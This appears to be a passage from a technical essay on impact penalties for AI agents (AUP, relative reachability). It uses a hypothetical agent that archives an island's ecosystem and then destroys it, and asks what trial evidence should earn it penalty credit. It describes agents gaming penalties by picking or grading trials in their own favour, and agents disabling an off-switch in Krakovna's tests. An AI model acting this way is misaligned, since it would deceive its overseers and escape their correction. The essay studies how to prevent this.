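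The bound also holds only if nobody picked the record for being good. Suppose laboratories test twenty archiving methods five times each, and every method has a true chance of success of about 0.55. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect record, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 64%, and an agent looking for a low penalty would choose that one. Dividing the 5% among the twenty methods lowers the bound for five successes from 0.55 to 0.30. That correction works only if someone registers every trial before it starts, so that failed trials can't be left out.

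The 50-year figure is also a forecast. Designers can account for this by setting a deadline and counting a trial as a success only if the rebuilt ecosystem passes its check in time. The bound then applies to the chance of success by the deadline.

### The credit that remains

With the single ecosystem reward, the AUP penalty is now 0.67 with or without an untested archive. An untested archive still lowers the relative reachability penalty from 0.74 to 0.50. As before, this is because "emptied, archive held" counts as a state the agent can still reach, even if the archive is useless.

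This leftover credit makes the repair fail in the running example. With β at about 16, an untested archive cuts the penalty from 12 to about 8. Emptying the island earns 10 extra units, which is more than the reduced penalty, so the agent still archives the island and then empties it.

The state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggested, which designers could learn from human feedback, remove this leftover credit. If only the two intact states have any weight, the penalty becomes

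$$d = \frac{1+\gamma_r}{2}\left(1 - p_L\,\gamma_r^{\,T}\right)$$

which is 0.995 with an untested archive and 0.995 with none. It falls to 0.66 after five successful trials and 0.45 after thirty. The designer can lower β to about 12 to keep the original penalty of 12, and an untested archive no longer changes the agent's decision. In a model with a hundred intact states the leftover was already tiny, so weights matter most in small models like this one.

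Three successful trials would bring the penalty down to about 9.3, and the agent would then empty the island. We can't determine from the statistics whether three successes should be enough. A designer who thinks they aren't has to raise β. With β at 26, even a method certain to work would leave a penalty just above 10, because of the 50-year delay.

### What should count as a trial?

The arithmetic is only as good as the trials behind it. A valid trial would have to meet at least five conditions.

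| Condition | An attempt that would not count |
|---|---|
| The material comes from the archive alone | Seeds blow in from a meadow next door |
| Someone other than the agent rebuilds and checks | The agent restores a plot and reports its own success |
| The scale is relevant | A fenced hectare with no room for a seabird colony |
| The check comes after a set period | Surveyors count seedlings in the first spring and leave |
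| The trial ends before the destruction begins | The agent counts a trial that is due to finish in 30 years |

"The archive alone" has to allow some outside help, because no archive can supply everything. A test could use surrogate mothers from a mainland species that would still be there after the island was cleared, but not adult birds from the island itself, since none would be left. By this standard, the black-footed ferret clone that bred with an ordinary male was a test of the frozen cells but not of the return of a species.

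Having someone other than the agent carry out and grade the trial avoids two problems. An agent whose penalty depends on the result has an incentive to grade it leniently. People might also switch the agent off after the clearance, so a trial that only the agent can carry out is weak evidence that the island would be restored.

The fifth condition stops an agent from claiming credit now for evidence it expects to get later. Waghmare and Sufi have a similar requirement for software agents, which lose credit for a backup unless the system confirms the copy before the action. On the island, credit requires confirming that somebody has turned similar samples into an ecosystem, not just that the samples are in the freezer.

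### Agents that count only what they have seen

The agent in the 2018 relative reachability experiments comes close to giving credit only for demonstrated reinstatement. Its reachability table starts with 1 for each state paired with itself and 0 for every other pair. When the agent moves from one state to another, it updates every pair of states that the move connects. Krakovna and colleagues used this as a practical approximation of reachability and didn't present it as a defence against optimistic forecasts. Still, an island agent built this way would give an untested archive no credit for rebuilding.

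It would then become too generous, because the method assumes that an action that worked once will always work. One successful rebuild would raise *p* from 0 to 1, whereas the lower bound would raise it only to 0.05. The method also joins moves that the agent saw on separate occasions. If the agent had watched a laboratory raise an animal from frozen cells, and had separately watched animals released on a reserve grow into a lasting population, the method would count the whole route from freezer to population as open. This is safe in a gridworld, where the state describes everything that matters, but with animals the state might leave out that those on the reserve had learned from experienced parents.

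Starting every entry at zero also has the same drawback as heavy discounting, because an agent that has never seen a young forest mature could stop it from maturing and incur no penalty. The pessimism should therefore apply only to what the agent could rebuild after destroying something, not to what the undisturbed world would have produced.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) built an agent that tests whether it can undo things by undoing them. When a robot learns a task by trial and error, a person usually has to put everything back after each attempt. Their agent instead learns two policies, one for doing the task and one for returning to the start. Before each action towards the task, it estimates how well the second policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent abandons the attempt and switches to the second policy. When a successful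 return is worth 1 and anything else 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back, so it corresponds to *p*.

The agent also tries to return at the end of every attempt, so failures soon correct a bad estimate. The island agent never gets such a correction. Eysenbach and colleagues guarded against overconfidence by training a group of separate estimators, usually 20. In the most cautious version, the agent turned back if any one estimate fell below the threshold, which works roughly like a lower confidence bound.

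In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, an agent using this method eventually did as well as a standard agent with half as many outside resets. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs along a clifftop, it needed about a tenth as many resets as the standard agent and ended up with a higher reward. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut outside resets by 78% without making the task take longer. But in another gridworld test, agents that used the cautious rule with a high threshold explored too little to solve the task.

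Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed rescue. That is acceptable for a simulated cheetah at the foot of a cliff, but on the island the first such visit would destroy an ecosystem. Their agent also treats all rescues as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. In a simulator the agent can compare the end state with the start exactly, whereas a real robot would have to judge from noisy sensors. They joke that if nobody can tell the two states apart, the robot has succeeded in leaving no trace. But a difference nobody can detect may still matter to someone, as it presumably would to the widow in Armstrong's bucket example.

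A more recent agent has a penalty that depends directly on observed returns. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a score Φ for each action in each state. After the agent takes the action, the program waits up to *K* steps to see whether the agent gets back to where it was, and records *y* as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\Phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Phi + \alpha\,y$$

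The agent loses λ(1 − Φ) of reward each time it acts, so actions it rarely comes back from carry larger penalties. Designers can start Φ at 0 so that the agent gets no credit before any trials. With α at 0.1, five returns in a row then raise Φ to 0.41, and thirty raise it to 0.96. These figures are close to the confidence bounds, although Φ is a moving average that gives old failures less and less weight.

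The agent fell off the edge over 99.8% less often than usual in a standard cliff-walking test. This is weaker support for the penalty than it looks, because when Sorstkins and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the critical component was a "rollback" that returns the agent to its previous state whenever a move looks bad enough. A simulator can do that on request, and having a rollback available is a bit like assuming that the archive works.

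### Wetlands that earn credit as they recover

Environmental regulators have faced a version of this problem for decades, because developers who want to destroy a habitat usually promise to restore another. In the United States, filling a wetland generally requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which can make the developer compensate for the loss. The developer can do this by buying credits from a mitigation bank, a site where a company or public agency restores wetlands and sells credits for the improvement.

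The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) ties the release of these credits to results at the site. A bank earns some when it finishes construction or planting, and more when particular plants and animals have established themselves. Regulators must withhold a significant share until the site fully meets its ecological standards. Those standards must be objective and verifiable, and regulators can base them on comparisons with similar natural wetlands. The bank's plan must include at least five years of monitoring, and more for slow-growing sites such as bogs and forested wetlands. The Corps' district engineer decides whether to release credits after reviewing the bank's evidence and consulting a team from several agencies, and can visit the site before deciding.

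This covers outside checking, a set period and payment for results, which is most of what the island rule needs. It also allows some credit based on forecasts. A bank can sell a percentage of the credits "projected at mitigation bank maturity" once it has secured the land, had its plan approved and set aside financial guarantees. Maryland lets banks request a schedule that releases more credits early. Under the state environment department's *Credit Release Schedule*, such a bank must keep enough money in reserve to replace the whole project until the site meets its final standards. Money is a reasonable safeguard when someone can use it to restore another marsh, but it would not help if the only frozen cells of a species had failed.

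The Code of Federal Regulations is more cautious about habitats that are difficult to replace, such as bogs, fens, springs and Atlantic white cedar swamps. If developers can't avoid damaging one, they should, where practicable, compensate by improving or protecting existing habitat of the same kind, because this is more certain to succeed than creating a new one. Regulators may also demand extra compensation for the time lag between the loss and its replacement.

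GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, examined 85 project files from three of the Corps' 38 districts, a sample too small to represent the country. Inspections were more common than in a 2005 review, when fewer than half of the files showed one. Officials in the St. Paul district said about 75% of the banks and similar sites they were monitoring mostly or fully complied with their terms. But those terms include requirements such as signs and fence posts, so the figure doesn't measure ecological success.

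In several files, the performance standards in the original plan had changed in later monitoring reports or had disappeared from them. Officials told GAO that they sometimes adjust a standard that turns out to be unrealistic, for instance after a drought. That may be sensible for a marsh, but an island project whose seabirds never came back could also pass if someone removed the seabirds from its standards.

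In one case the system worked, though not perfectly. In July 2016 the Corps' Jacksonville district found invasive plants all over a bank's site and quickly stopped the bank from selling credits. It allowed sales again that December because an inspection found that the problem was improving, without waiting for it to be fixed.

Standards also come under commercial pressure, because waiting for results delays a mitigation bank's income. Mitigation Banking Inc's industry article *Army Corps Signals Major Changes for Mitigation Bank Permitting* reports that in 2026 the Corps signalled "more realistic credit release schedules" to make banks more profitable. If an agent had to wait 50 years for permission to do its task, its owners would have a similar reason to ask for an easier test.

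Mitigation banks provide evidence about paying for results, but not about restoring something from an archive, because the bank restores a different wetland from the one the developer fills. It usually does so on land that still has suitable soil and living wetlands nearby. Even with those advantages, the wetlands in the long-term review fell short of natural ones after a century, and a five-year check could easily miss such a gap.

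### What would the trials cost?

Researchers could test reinstatement without clearing any of the island. They could take samples from it and try to build a copy on ground that is already bare, such as an old mine or an islet that goats have stripped. A failed trial would then waste time and money but leave the island intact, whereas thirty trials on the island itself, each on a hundredth of its area, would use up almost a third of it. Some trials would fail because the soil and weather differ from the island's. This would make the record too pessimistic, which is safer here than making it too optimistic.

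People who think most wild lives are bad would object to the successes instead, because each one would add another population of animals that starve and fall ill. The rule gives its defenders no good way to answer this objection.

Small trials may also predict large ones badly. With the earlier figures, a 0.99 chance of recovering each species gives a plot with ten species a 90% chance of recovering them all, but an island with a hundred species only a 37% chance. A long run of successes on plots would therefore overstate the island's chances. A confidence bound allows for luck in the trials, but it can't correct for trials that are easier than the real task.

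A penalty could give credit for reinstatement only at the scale that people have tested. If people had rebuilt thirty meadows, the agent would get credit for being able to rebuild a meadow, but it would get none for an island with predators and seabird colonies until somebody had rebuilt something comparable. This rule is strict, and someone other than the agent would have to judge what counts as comparable.

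The 50-year wait is harder to avoid. Thirty trials run side by side need not take longer than one, but nobody who started them today could use the results before the 2070s. Trials on ponds and meadows of annual plants would finish sooner, but their results would apply only to ponds and meadows. Designers could also give credit in stages, as wetland banking does. If trial sites had reliably regained their soil and plants after ten years, the penalty could treat "an island with soil and plants" as reachable while still counting "an intact island" as out of reach. Credit would then still depend on what people have achieved. Counting the same ten-year result as partial evidence that the seabirds will return would make the penalty rely on a forecast again.

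Until the results arrive, the agent receives the full penalty for emptying the island. Waiting is a serious loss only if clearing the island would do much more good than the gentler measures, and if ending the animals' lives is good.

### Would the rule discourage useful work?

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it might seem to penalize an agent for developing restoration technology. Suppose an eruption has already stripped a second island bare, and there is an auxiliary reward for its ecosystem being intact. After five successful trials, the agent helps complete a sixth. The bound rises from 0.55 to 0.61, the attainable reward rises with it, and the agent incurs a penalty of about 0.07 for doing something useful.

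Designers can avoid this by leaving the evidence out of the comparison. They would read *p*_L from the trial record and use the same figure for "act" and "do nothing", updating both when new results came in. A trial that other people carry out causes no penalty anyway, because it would have happened even if the agent had done nothing. Under the rule, a cloning laboratory that has never rebuilt anything doesn't count as a new ability.

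Dropping gains from the penalty would be simpler but riskier. Turner and colleagues included them so that an agent would be penalized for avoiding shutdown. In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted both gains and losses. Krakovna and colleagues also warned that counting gains can discourage an agent from making improvements that people want. Their general formula adds up changes from many sources of value, which don't all have to follow the same rule. A designer could count only losses for the ecosystem rewards, and both gains and losses for a reward that the agent earns while it is switched on.

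For the same reason, the penalty should use an upper bound, not a lower bound, for abilities that raise it. If an agent has never resisted shutdown, a lower bound based on its record would treat it as unable to resist, which would make the penalty dangerously lenient.

The rule could also remove the agent's reason to make an archive. If only the intact states carry weight, or if the penalty is AUP, an untested archive doesn't change the penalty, so an agent that is going to empty the island anyway saves a year by not making one. That would be a loss, because archives are useful to science and are the only material for future trials. An agent that already held an archive could also delete it without penalty.

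A separate reward for archiving solves most of this. Suppose the agent earns one unit of reward for a complete archive, whether it then empties the island or leaves it alone. That gives the agent a reason to fill the freezer but no extra reason to empty the island. An auxiliary reward for the archive's continued existence would protect it from deletion. Conservation organizations could also make the archive themselves, as they did for the black-footed ferret.

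### Other repairs

Designers could try to close the loophole without any trials. The next table compares the options for discounted relative reachability, assuming a 50-year rebuild and a discount factor of 0.99 a year. Each figure is the share that an archive removes from the penalty for emptying the island. Methods that rely on the agent's forecast use a forecast of 0.9.

| Repair | Removed by an untested archive | Removed after thirty successful trials |
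|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% |
| Demonstrated reinstatement only | 33% | 70% |
| Weight on living states only | 54% | 54% |
| Both of these | 0% | 55% |
| Rebuilt island as a separate state, equal weights | 51% | 51% |
| Rebuilt island as a separate state, all weight on the original | 0% | 0% |

Putting the weight on living states removes the credit for merely owning an archive, but it doesn't correct the false forecast, so more than half of the penalty still disappears when nobody has tested the archive. The two repairs work much better together than either alone.

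Treating a rebuilt island as a different state fixes the coarse description that let a copy pass for the original. But, as in the six-state model, this blocks the archive's credit only if all the weight is on the original, and then no archive earns credit, even after a thousand successful trials. That suits someone who agrees with Elliot that a restored place has lost its history, but not someone who would be content with a working ecosystem, because the penalty gives no credit for being able to restore one.

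Another option is to charge the agent for each year in which the ecosystem is missing. This matters most for undiscounted relative reachability, which would otherwise give no penalty when a rebuild is certain. Suppose the charge is one unit a year, discounted at 0.99. The total is 100 units for an island that never recovers and about 40 for one that certainly recovers after 50 years. If the agent gives rebuilding a 0.9 chance, the expected total is only about 46, so an untested archive still removes more than half of the charge. The expected total is 100(1 − *p*γᵀ), which contains the same factor as before. Charging for missing years closes the part of the loophole that comes from ignoring delay, but it depends on the trial record as much as the original penalties do.

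Requiring human approval could in principle close every part of the loophole, since a person can refuse a plan for reasons that no formula includes. Approval becomes tiresome when an agent needs it constantly. In recorded runs of software agents, the gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have required it about 1.6 times per harmless run. Requests to empty an island would be rare enough for someone to read them properly. But if a request contains only the agent's forecast of 0.9, the approver would be relying on the same false figure as the penalty. The Corps' engineers decide on credits by looking at evidence from the site, and an approver for the island could likewise ask how many times anyone has rebuilt an ecosystem from an archive like this one, and who checked.
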